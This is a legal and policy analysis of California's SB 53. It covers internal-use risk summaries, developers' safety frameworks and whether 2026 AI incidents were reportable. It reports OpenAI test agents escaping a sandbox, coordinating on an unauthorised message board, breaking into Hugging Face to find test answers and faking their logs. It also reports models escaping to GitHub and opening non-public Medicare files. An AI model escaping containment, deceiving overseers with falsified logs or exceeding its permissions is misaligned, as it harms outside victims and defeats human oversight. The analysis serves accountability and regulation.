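The schedule must still be "reasonable", and a court could decide that it was not. The Act offers only the three-month default for comparison, and a shorter interval is plainly safe. A company could defend six months by pointing to European practice. OpenAI, for example, says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models under the EU's code. A yearly summary would be much harder to defend, since a company can train, use and release a model within a year.

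The three-month schedule applies until the developer writes to Cal OES with a different one. If Larkspur misses a filing on 1 October and writes on 5 October to announce a six-month schedule, the letter does not excuse the missed filing. Publishing the new schedule on its website may not be enough to change the deadline, because the Act requires the developer to communicate the schedule to Cal OES.

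The subdivision ends with the words "with written updates, as appropriate", which have two plausible meanings. The more natural reading is that a developer must write again when it changes its schedule, because the words directly follow the clause about communicating the schedule. They could also mean that a developer must update the *summary* between filings when something important changes. This reading would make the duty much more useful, but "as appropriate" would leave the developer to decide when an update was due. Larkspur can satisfy both readings by sending an update whenever a new finding would make its last summary misleading.

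### Where the contents come from

Subdivision (d) does not require a developer to carry out assessments, and it sets no minimum content for the summary. The assessments come from the frontier AI framework, which must describe how the developer approaches assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" (section 22757.12(a)(10)). The review before extensive internal use, under (a)(4), can also produce assessments.

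The summaries can therefore only be as good as the promises in the framework. Suppose Larkspur had to choose between two sentences for its framework:

- "Larkspur will assess the catastrophic risk from internal use of each frontier model before staff begin using it, before giving it any new permission, and at least once a month after that."
- "Larkspur assesses risks from internal use where appropriate."

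If Larkspur chose the first sentence and then skipped August's assessment, it would break its own framework and could face a civil penalty. Its next summary would still cover at least two monthly assessments, plus any triggered by new permissions. If it chose the second, it could go a whole quarter without an assessment, send Cal OES nothing of substance and claim to have complied. The Act therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer the vaguer sentence.

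A developer probably needs some process for managing catastrophic risks from internal use, but the Act does not specify how demanding it must be. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a statement that a company has no process would not meet that definition. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection leaves some doubt, because it describes the bill as setting no particular standards for disclosures and requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. "Whether" suggests that a company could lawfully answer that it doesn't.

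A developer can also weaken its promises later, but it must publish a materially changed framework and a justification within 30 days, so anyone who compares the two versions can see what it dropped.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of more specific promises. Its imaginary developer runs light evaluations each time the effective computing power doubles, after each phase of later training, before new teams get access, before the model gets new tools, and before it runs significant internal operations. METR does not present the draft as the state of the art. But if Larkspur adopted those triggers, giving Kestrel to the research team in July and letting it change training code in August would each require an evaluation, which would give Larkspur results to summarise.

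### What the largest developers have promised

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the Act took effect. Anthropic says the framework covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, AI sabotage and loss of control, and includes a tiered system for evaluating models. Sabotage is the risk most relevant to internal use, because a model that writes a company's code has many chances to damage it. Anthropic's announcement gives no schedule for the summaries. It also distinguishes the framework from the company's older Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary, so a promise that appears only in that policy is not obviously part of the framework that the Act requires Anthropic to follow.

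OpenAI has made a similar split between its Frontier Governance Framework and its Preparedness Framework, and the first has an unusually narrow rule about internal use. Its processes apply to models deployed externally and, for risks from a model circumventing oversight, "in some cases internally". OpenAI does not list those cases. The Act gives circumvention as an example of internal-use risk ("including"), so a framework that covers only that example looks incomplete. An employee who used an unreleased model to design a pathogen would create a risk from internal use even if the model never evaded oversight.

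OpenAI gives no schedule for sending Cal OES a summary, though it could reply that other passages fill the gap. It says risk assessment may take place during development, and it may approve a model for internal use once the remaining risk is acceptable. It also promises to document why it accepts the risk and which foreseeable changes would undermine that judgment. Those documents would be an obvious basis for a summary.

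Google has one framework, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which distinguishes between misuse by people and misbehaviour by the model. If a model could help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, Google requires its deployment safeguards to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before external release, but not before internal use. It says that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, deal effectively with the risk of misuse by insiders. That conclusion is an assessment of risk from internal use, so if it covers catastrophic harm, the Act seems to require Google to summarise it for Cal OES.

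Google goes further on model misbehaviour. Once a model has enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control, the company will carry out "periodic" assessments that take account of high-risk internal uses, though it names no interval. A governance body must also approve such uses in advance. Google also aims to share information with governments when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, a much higher threshold than the Act's "any assessment".

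*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to write a separate compliance document. It is more critical of the new governance section, which does not identify who makes which decisions or who can block a deployment. This omission is serious for internal use because no customer or outside tester sees the model at that stage.

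Meta's promise is the closest to the wording of the Act. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* commits the company to assess catastrophic risk from internal use regularly and to give "relevant authorities" a summary in an internal-use risk report. The report will draw on monitoring and on evaluations tied to specific ways that internal use could go wrong. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for it. Meta also promises faster updates if it sees relevant capabilities increasing at an unprecedented rate. But it sets no interval for "regularly" and will send summaries "as appropriate", whereas the Act makes them compulsory.

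xAI's framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August 2025, 40 days before Newsom signed the law. It concentrates on malicious use and loss of control, and sorts worrying behaviour into categories such as vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and a propensity to deceive. It is useful background on how xAI thinks about risk, but weak evidence of how xAI meets a duty that did not exist when the framework was written. Someone judging an xAI filing should use the framework that was on the company's website on the filing date.

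OpenAI, Google and Meta don't specify any number of weeks or months in their promises about internal use. The Act only requires a developer to communicate its schedule to Cal OES, not to publish it, so the public can't tell from these promises when a summary is due.

### Public reports of a similar kind

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover some of the same ground as the confidential summaries. It introduced them in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February and has sections on their timing, contents, redactions and external review. According to the news article *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*, the reports appear every three to six months and describe what Anthropic's models can do, how those abilities could lead to harm and what the company has done about it. Outside experts must review the reports under certain conditions.

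Subdivision (d) requires the developer to transmit its summary to Cal OES, so publishing a Risk Report does not satisfy it. The developer could send Cal OES a copy of the report, but would have to check that it covered every assessment of internal use since the last filing. If the report came out every six months, the developer would also need to file something in between or notify Cal OES of a six-month schedule.

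*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests that companies could publish redacted versions of the confidential summaries they already have to write, with little extra work. This is sensible, but it depends on the company having written something substantial for the state.

### How long an assessment can wait

A summary can describe results that are already months old. Suppose Larkspur files on 1 July and finishes an assessment of Kestrel on 2 July. The next filing is due on 1 October, so the state learns the result 91 days after the assessment ends. If Larkspur finishes on 30 September, the state learns the result the next day. If assessments are equally likely to finish on any day between filings, the average wait is half the interval, or about 46 days. A six-month schedule would double the longest wait to about 182 days and the average to about 91.

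These figures hold only if each summary covers everything up to the day the developer sends it. Companies often stop collecting material earlier to leave time for drafting and legal review. If Larkspur closes its list on 30 June and files on 31 July, an assessment finished on 1 July is not reported until 31 October, 122 days later. The average wait rises by the length of the drafting period, from about 46 days to about 77.

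The wait for an assessment to be finished adds to this delay. If staff start using Kestrel on 6 July and Larkspur finishes its first assessment on 20 August, the state could not have learned anything from a summary during those 45 days, whatever the schedule. Larkspur can remove that wait by promising in its framework to finish the assessment before use begins.

The assumption that assessments finish on random days may also be generous. A company chooses when it assesses and files, so it could finish its most awkward assessments just after each filing without breaking any rule in subdivision (d).

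### The example of GPT-6 Astra

The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a real case to compare with these delays. On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. It also paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls. On 3 September, 27 days after the announcement, OpenAI began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations.

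OpenAI's filing schedule is not known. If it files at the end of each calendar quarter, its first summary after the announcement was due on 30 September, 54 days after the announcement and 27 days after the release began. If one of its filing dates fell in August, Cal OES could have had a summary before the release. Assuming a three-month schedule and no other information about the dates, the chance that a filing date fell in the 27 days between the announcement and the release is 27 divided by 91, or about 30%.

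*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, a slightly longer window than the first model's. The table shows how likely a filing date is to fall within each window.

| Time between summaries | Longest wait | Average wait | Chance of a filing within 27 days (Astra) | Chance of a filing within 42 days (Mythos Preview) |
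|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 30 days | 15 days | 90% | Certain |
| Three months | 91 days | 46 days | 30% | 46% |
| Six months | 182 days | 91 days | 15% | 23% |

The Astra example has limits. A finding about what a model can do is not necessarily an assessment of the risk from using it internally, though a company that decides which internal work must stop has presumably considered that risk. OpenAI may also have finished the relevant assessment before 7 August. And OpenAI's announcement was public, so Cal OES could read about it in the news. The summary would matter more if a company made a similar finding and did not announce it.

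A developer can shorten the wait through the schedule it gives Cal OES. Larkspur could promise a summary every three months and another within ten days of finishing any assessment that finds a materially higher risk. On that schedule, a finding on 7 August would reach the state by 17 August, 17 days before a release on 3 September. Maheshwari and colleagues similarly recommend that a developer write a new risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and argue in it that the model is safe to use.

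### What a useful summary contains

Maheshwari and colleagues wrote their guide so that one report could satisfy SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code. They note that SB 53 and RAISE leave developers "significant discretion" over what to include. They mainly recommend that a report describe the safeguards and the risks that remain. They also suggest that companies focus on their most capable or riskiest internal model, and give most details about insider threats to regulators rather than the public.

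For SB 53, a developer should still list every assessment, because the Act refers to "any assessment", but it can give the riskiest model most of the space. A summary that would help Cal OES should cover:

- the period, and the date on which the developer finished each assessment;
- which models staff are using, roughly how many people use them, and what the models have permission to do;
- what has changed since the last summary;
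- the results for weapons, for unsupervised cyberattacks and other crimes, and for evading control, which are the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk;
- how the company monitors the model, and whether the model has ever got around the monitoring;
- why the company accepts the remaining risk, and what would change its mind;
- what it has not assessed;
- any release or major new internal use that it plans before the next summary.

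The last item addresses the delay. If Larkspur tells Cal OES in its July summary that it expects to give Kestrel access to training code in August, the state can ask questions before that happens, even though the next summary isn't due until October.

A summary from Larkspur might read like this:

> **Internal-use summary from Larkspur, 1 July to 30 September**
>
> Kestrel is our most capable model. About 400 employees have used it since 6 July, mostly to write code. Since 10 August it has also had permission to change training code, and 12 engineers supervise that work. We finished one assessment on 3 July, before staff began using Kestrel, and another on 7 August, before we let it change training code. We found that Kestrel can give expert-level help with biological weapons and can carry out serious cyberattacks. We block requests for help with weapons from everyone except nine named safety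 staff. Our monitor caught 47 of 50 staged attempts to reach stored model weights, and we have not seen Kestrel try to avoid the monitor in ordinary work. We accept the remaining risk because a second person must approve any access to the weights. We will withdraw Kestrel's permission to change training code if the monitor catches fewer than 90% of staged attempts, or if Kestrel tries to avoid it in ordinary work. We have not yet studied tasks that Kestrel agents assign to one another without instructions from staff. We expect to release Kestrel in October and will send an update first if our assessment changes.

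The ban on materially false or misleading statements also applies to this document, so praising the monitor while leaving out the three missed attempts could be a violation. Cal OES can also use the numbers to check whether Larkspur's confidence is justified. Catching 47 out of 50 attempts is a rate of 94%, above the company's 90% threshold, but a monitor with a true catch rate of only 90% would still catch 47 or more out of 50 about a quarter of the time. If Larkspur had reported only the percentage, Cal OES could not have worked that out or known to ask for more tests.

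## The 2026 incidents tested against the definition

Three events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 can be tested against the definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test. The company stopped its staff from using an unreleased model after several incidents. An agent also opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. No public account mentions an injury, which rules out the two of the four kinds of critical safety incident that require one. Whether the events qualify therefore depends mostly on the kind involving deception.

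### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computers, and confined the models to an isolated environment. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test.

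Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August. The break-in took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI attributed it to its agents on 20 July. If the attack was a critical safety incident and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report was due on 4 August.

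**Theft of weights.** No public account mentions anyone copying or altering a frontier model's weights, and the clause would also need an injury.

**Loss of control.** The agents left the environment OpenAI had confined them to, which is a loss of control in any ordinary sense. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, said at the August hearing that the phrase has technical and legal meanings, according to the transcript published by CalMatters. He said OpenAI considers whether a model was pursuing the objective it was given and whether people could contain it, and he declined to classify the attack until the investigation ended. OpenAI has an argument on the first factor, because the agents were still trying to pass the test, but a weak one on the second, because Hugging Face stopped the attack. Neither factor affects the filing requirement, because nobody was hurt.

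**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The conduct fits the definition. Jonathan Snow, who runs the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, told the same hearing that no human directed the intrusions. On the narrow reading, the event still falls outside the definition because no known loss comes near a billion dollars. On the broad reading, any harm is enough, and Hugging Face did suffer some, so the question is whether OpenAI could have foreseen harm on a catastrophic scale. OpenAI could point out that the agents had a very limited goal and that it found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data. But Hugging Face distributes models and data to many other organisations, and an intruder who tampered with them could do damage well beyond one company. I don't expect a court to find this question easy.

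**Deception of the developer** is the only kind of critical safety incident that could plausibly cover the attack. Mission Local, summarising an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents had set up without permission, that about 700 joined the attack, and that agents faked parts of their activity logs.

The agents deceived OpenAI by falsifying logs of their work for it. Escaping from the test environment was not deceptive in itself. The agents' aim is less clear. If they changed the entries to keep staff from finding out about the message board or the escape, they were subverting OpenAI's monitoring. If they only wanted a bad answer to look like a good one, they were fooling the program that scored the test, and OpenAI could argue that a scorer is not one of its "controls".

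SB 53's exception covers evaluations designed to elicit deception that subverts the developer's controls, but OpenAI said its evaluation measured hacking. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation therefore overstates the exception. OpenAI also tried to contain the agents, which suggests it had not set out to observe an escape.

OpenAI's best reply is that a model in a hacking test is meant to defeat security, and that hiding its tracks is part of the skill. If the written plan listed concealment among the abilities under test, the exception could cover hiding tracks on the practice targets. It would be a stretch to apply the exception to OpenAI's own records, or to anything the agents did on another company's servers.

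The harder element is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Lindsay told the hearing that three unusual conditions had combined: the agents' improvised way of passing messages, an unusually persistent internal prototype, and tests run with reduced safeguards. He said these do not represent normal deployment, but the definition of catastrophic risk also covers development, so conditions inside the laboratory count.

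OpenAI's response is some evidence that its view of the risk changed. It stopped the tests, deactivated the prototype and, in Lindsay's words, "completely redesigned" its testing environment. But it may have done so because of the escape, and the Act's test is what the *deception* demonstrated.

The most useful fact would be whether the false log entries helped delay OpenAI's recognition of the attack. Hugging Face noticed the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. If OpenAI's staff had read the logs and believed them, a safeguard against a very capable hacker had failed, and the case for reporting would be strong. If nobody was reading them, the delay came from poor monitoring and the deception added little. The investigators could not fully answer questions like this because they had agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

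On the public facts, the attack arguably qualified, and a cautious developer in OpenAI's position would have filed a report. The deadline is also arguable. If OpenAI learned of the false entries only while investigating in August, say on the 10th, it discovered the deception then and had until 25 August to report it. But Mission Local also says that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If that activity included falsified logs, and OpenAI found them by 31 May, a report could have been due by 15 June, almost four weeks before the break-in.

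After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. Kyla Guru, an Anthropic policy manager, told the hearing that a test environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake, although the prompt told Claude that it had no access. The real organisations had names very similar to those of the invented targets. On this account, Claude neither escaped nor misled Anthropic, so the incidents do not meet the first element of the deception category. Guru added that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. Its part in the events would have been outside the reporting duty even if someone had been hurt.

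### The long-horizon model

On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal deployment of a different unreleased model, built to work on long tasks, after several incidents. In one, according to KQED, the model left its isolated environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

OpenAI cannot easily rely on the exception for evaluations, because it had deployed the model for internal work. Whether the event counts as a critical safety incident therefore depends on whether the model deceived the company and how much risk that showed. Posting on a public website is nearly the opposite of hiding, and KQED did not report any concealment, so on those facts the event was not a critical safety incident.

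The answer would change if the model had disguised what it was doing to get past a check. One disguised command might be too slight to demonstrate a materially increased risk, but several in a few weeks together could, and OpenAI would then have to ask when it had seen enough to recognise the pattern. The pause would count against any claim that nothing had changed. Since OpenAI knew of the incidents by 20 July, a report on them would have been due on 4 August at the latest.

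If the pause was based on an assessment of catastrophic risk, OpenAI's next internal-use summary to the state should still cover this model. On a calendar-quarter schedule, the summary was due on 30 September, 72 days after OpenAI told the public.

### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

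The reporting duty applies wherever an incident happens, so it doesn't matter that the portal was in Australia, but the event doesn't meet the definition. It isn't the loss of control kind, because exposing someone's records, however private, is not a bodily injury. There is no sign of stolen weights. Opening the files without permission might amount to a cyberattack, but even the broad reading would require a foreseeable route to mass harm, and reading files on one portal falls far short of that.

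Deception is again the only remaining ground. OpenAI did not know about the event for two months, but that does not prove deception, since a company can miss an event because nobody looked. The event would qualify only if the agent had hidden its actions from OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Because the 15-day deadline runs from discovery, a company can report on time long after an incident. If the event had qualified as a critical safety incident, OpenAI's report would have been due between 17 August and 15 September, depending on the day in August when it found out. The notice to Australia came more than ten weeks after the event, and it was within 15 days of discovery only if OpenAI learned of the event on 26 August or later.

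| Kind of incident | Hugging Face | Long-horizon model | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | No | No | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Only on the broad reading, and doubtful | No harm reported | Very unlikely on either reading |
| Loss of control | No injury | No injury | No injury |
| Deception of the developer | Arguable, because of the faked logs | Only if the model concealed something | Only if the agent concealed it from OpenAI |
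| Report due, if it qualified | 4 August, counting from 20 July | 4 August at the latest | 17 August to 15 September |

### Whether anyone filed

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI, or any other company, has filed an incident report with Cal OES.

The closest anyone came to an answer was at the August hearing, when Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Snow whether any reports had arrived through the portal. Without saying yes or no, he replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and sharing information with them, and that the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold". Earlier he had told the committee that the state knew of the incidents through voluntary public disclosure, not a legal duty to report. That makes it unlikely that OpenAI had filed a report on Hugging Face by then, but it doesn't rule out a later one, or a report about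 something else.

KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the spokesperson did not name Cal OES. Journalists cannot use a records request to find out whether OpenAI notified Cal OES, because incident reports are exempt from the Public Records Act.

Snow's remark about the threshold also deserves less weight than it has received. He did not say which element was missing, and the surrounding discussion left out the deception category of incident. Bauer-Kahan described the test as 50 deaths or injuries or a billion dollars of damage, and the committee's background paper listed death, bodily injury or more than a billion dollars in damage. Either description would rule out the attack without any examination of the logs. Snow also spoke on 10 August, before the investigators' findings about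 faked entries came out later that month.

His view doesn't bind a court. The Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties under the Act, has announced an investigation into the attack. A court could therefore still find that OpenAI should have filed, though I have seen nothing to suggest that the investigation is about the filing.

### The argument over a wider definition

The press largely accepted Snow's answer. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by Mission Local on 9 September, says the law also didn't cover incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or a German website that OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked in May. This accurately describes how the state has applied the law. As a reading of the text, it is probably right about Anthropic but less certain about Hugging Face.

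Senator Scott Wiener's comments on his own law became more critical over the year. In February he said that it was too soon to judge the law and that outside audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In July, just after the attack, he told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but that the work wasn't finished. In September he told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

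He is probably right. SB 1047 counted an event as a safety incident, even without an injury, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting on its own and a critical failure of the developer's controls. The attack fits both descriptions. OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk, as it could under SB 53, but whether the agents had deceived anyone would not have mattered. Under SB 1047's 72-hour limit, a report would have been due on 23 July.

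Supporters of the present definition have two main arguments. The first is that a broader definition would produce too many reports. A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". AI agents routinely get around small obstacles, and an agency that received a report each time would struggle to find the serious incidents. Lindsay said that OpenAI's investigators were going through billions of agent actions. If only one action in a million looked like an attempt to evade a control, a billion actions would produce 1,000 reports.

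The volume of reports is a good argument against requiring one for every evasion, but a much weaker one against a rule about harm to outsiders. Anthropic's review of 141,000 logs found three intrusions, or one per 47,000 logs, which is too few for the reports to have overwhelmed anybody.

The second argument is that reports could leak sensitive information. A report on a break-in can describe weaknesses in both the victim's and the developer's systems, perhaps before anyone has fixed them. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state may share reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and each extra copy increases the risk of a leak. This argument is weaker because the 15-day form requires little technical detail. OpenAI publicly disclosed far more about the Hugging Face incident than the form requires.

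Bauer-Kahan, a critic of the definition, said the companies' voluntary accounts of what happened were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would produce. That may be true of the incidents they chose to publish, but KQED points out that silence from other developers doesn't mean nothing happened to them. A company that discloses voluntarily can also limit what outsiders examine. OpenAI restricted the outside investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and excluded questions about its own handling of the incident.

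With a wider definition, a developer would still have to report only what it discovers. Anthropic found its three cases because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. A broader duty could even give a careless company a reason to look less, unless the law also required it to monitor its models.

### The attempts to amend the law

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI published a request on Friday 21 August to amend SB 53. The change would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

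Sources disagree on how much of a reversal this was. Engadget says that OpenAI opposed "the bill in 2024", which must mean SB 1047, since SB 53 did not exist until 2025. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of fragmented regulation in an August 2025 letter to Newsom that did not name SB 53, and calls the request a change of emphasis.

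OpenAI's wording would cover the Hugging Face incident and probably the Medicare portal one. It would not cover the long-horizon model's post on GitHub, which, as KQED describes it, did not breach anyone else's security. The sentences OpenAI published are about monitoring, and don't say that a company that finds such conduct must tell the state. Unless lawmakers also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, OpenAI could comply with its own proposal, detect another incident like the one at Hugging Face, and have no clearer duty to report it than before.

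The request left the Legislature ten days to act, because California's constitution stops it from passing most bills after 31 August in an even-numbered year. Nothing suggests that lawmakers acted on the request in that time. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September Wiener and two legislators from New York and Illinois asked the leading laboratories to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, verified by third parties. They said that the pact should not replace government action.

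Newsom's office answered the criticism by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". That is true of some parts of the Act, but neither the Department of Technology's annual review nor Cal OES's power to make regulations covers which kinds of incident count, so only a new statute can change the definition. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General make rules, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, but lawmakers removed that power.

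Pressure for one grew in the autumn. The California State Assembly's privacy committee scheduled a hearing for 27 October, the *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*, to review how the law was working. On 10 November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still had to ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents" reaches the government. The state agencies' proposals followed on 18 November.

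According to Rob Wiblin's account, the proposed two-day limit and duty to report any loss of control go further than OpenAI's request. They would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack by 22 July, 13 days earlier than current law would if the attack qualified as a critical safety incident. OpenAI would also have had to report the long-horizon model's escape. Whether it had to report the Medicare event would depend on whether the agent had gone beyond what OpenAI allowed it to do, so a new statute would need to define loss of control, which the current one does not.

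None of this was law when Wiblin wrote, so a developer that discovers an incident before lawmakers act still has to consider the kind of incident that involves deception, which the August hearing did not discuss.

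## What the state does with the filings, and how a missing one comes to light

Cal OES must review every incident report that a frontier developer submits. Section 22757.13(d) doesn't set a deadline for the review or describe what it involves. The chapter also gives Cal OES no power to demand more information, fine a developer or order it to fix something. If Larkspur reports that Kestrel faked its logs, Cal OES staff can ask questions, warn another agency or alert the Attorney General, but Larkspur could ignore the questions without violating the chapter.

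Cal OES may review reports from members of the public but doesn't have to. The Act doesn't require it to review internal-use summaries either, though lawmakers must have expected someone to read them, since they required Cal OES to limit access to people who need to know.

The table shows how the Act treats each kind of document, including the reports that developers' employees can make to the Attorney General.

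| Document | Duty to review | Public records request | Express permission to pass it on | Yearly report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's incident report | Yes | Exempt | Yes | Yes, by Cal OES |
| Incident report from the public | No, but Cal OES may | Exempt | Yes | Only if Cal OES reviewed it |
| Employee's report | None stated | Exempt | Yes | Only if the Attorney General reviewed it |
| Internal-use summary | None stated | Exempt | No | No |

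### Who can read a filing

Anyone can ask a California agency for its documents under the Public Records Act, but all four kinds of document in the table are exempt. The Legislature's stated reason is that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

The exemption covers the reports but not every related record. If Larkspur writes to Cal OES to set a six-month schedule for its summaries, the letter doesn't report an incident or an assessment, so a journalist would have a better chance of getting the letter than a summary. A request for the number of filings might also succeed if Cal OES already keeps a count. Cal OES could still rely on other exemptions in either case.

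Cal OES must also limit access to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to personnel with a specific need to know. This clearly covers the summaries, and probably also any incident report in which the developer answered yes to the question about internal use, as Larkspur did when Kestrel faked its logs. Fewer officials may therefore be able to read about an incident inside a laboratory than about one involving a released model.

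### Passing filings on

Under section 22757.13(e), the Attorney General and Cal OES may send reports of critical safety incidents, and reports from employees, to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The Act allows this sharing but does not require it, although CalMatters wrote before the law took effect that the state would share incident reports with legislators and the Governor. California's Public Records Act does not govern copies held by Congress, a federal agency or the Legislature, though other disclosure laws with their own exemptions may.

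This permission does not mention internal-use summaries. The omission looks deliberate, because the next subdivision, which exempts documents from records requests, lists the summaries alongside the other two kinds of report (AGORA reproduces both subdivisions). Courts often infer that lawmakers meant to leave something out of one list if they included it in a neighbouring one. The need-to-know rule also suggests that the omission was deliberate.

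There are reasonable arguments that Cal OES can share the summaries. The Act doesn't expressly forbid it, and it limits access to "personnel" without saying they must work for Cal OES. The Attorney General can also seek a penalty when a summary is not "compliant", which would be hard to judge without reading it. The most plausible reading is that Cal OES can show a summary to an official whose work requires it, such as a state lawyer checking whether it complies, but cannot circulate it to legislators for their information. The Governor has a better claim than most officials to see a summary, because Cal OES is part of the Governor's office.

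Secrecy doesn't fully explain the difference, since summaries and incident reports can both reveal weak points in a company's safeguards. In July 2025 the draft bill would have made developers publish their assessments of internal-use risk, so nobody would have needed permission to share them. Lawmakers may not have revisited the sharing rule when they later made the assessments confidential, though nothing in the committee's analyses confirms this.

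The gap matters most for unreleased models. Larkspur's sample summary disclosed Kestrel's ability to help with biological weapons and the staged attempts that its monitor missed. Cal OES staff can read the summary. A state health official planning for biological attacks might be able to, if Cal OES accepts that she needs to know. A legislator drafting a bill on internal use probably can't, and no clause clearly lets Cal OES send the summary to the federal government. The public must wait for the October transparency report, and no report would be due if Larkspur kept Kestrel for its own staff.

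The same facts about an unreleased model could reach more of the government through an incident report or an employee's report than through the company's own assessment. If Kestrel reached the weights by deceiving Larkspur, the incident report could go to the Legislature. So could an employee's report to the Attorney General that the monitor was too weak.

### The yearly reports

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it does not have to cover the internal-use summaries. The Attorney General must produce a similar yearly report on what employees have disclosed.

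Cal OES will find it hard to keep companies anonymous when there are so few of them. If it wrote that one developer's agents had escaped a hacking test and attacked a site that hosts AI models, readers would know which developer it meant. The first report may therefore give little more than the number of incidents of each kind.

Even a count of zero for 2026 would be hard to interpret. It could mean that no developer filed a report, that Cal OES had not yet reviewed a report that arrived in December, or that Cal OES decided a reported event was not a critical safety incident. Cal OES has already taken that view of the attack on Hugging Face, so the count could exclude the attack even if OpenAI had reported it.

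The Department of Technology must review who the Act covers by 1 January 2027. It must aim for definitions that a company can apply before it starts training, and align them with any federal definition as far as that suits the Act's purposes. Only the Legislature can change the definitions, and a change would affect who has to file.

The California Department of Technology took comments through an online form until the end of May 2026 and told commenters not to include confidential or proprietary information. The department may therefore know little about the unpublished training runs that its definitions have to fit.

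Neither report seems to have been published yet, which is unsurprising before the deadline. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* web page listed nothing under SB 53 in late August 2026. Both reports should also appear on a state website that collects agencies' reports to lawmakers, according to the California State Assembly's *Record of State and Local Agency Reports Received* (2026).

### Who reads the filings, and how many there are

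Cal OES has not published how many people work on the filings. The best-documented appointment is Michael Chen, whom the California Council on Science and Technology placed there as AI Science Advisor in June 2026. According to Friedrich (2026), *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety*, Chen advises senior leaders on critical safety incidents, cyber defence and the risks of internal deployment, including sabotage by AI agents. He previously worked at METR, where he helped review a developer's own report on sabotage risk, which is relevant experience for reading the summaries. The council placed a second adviser, Justin Norman, at the Department of Technology.

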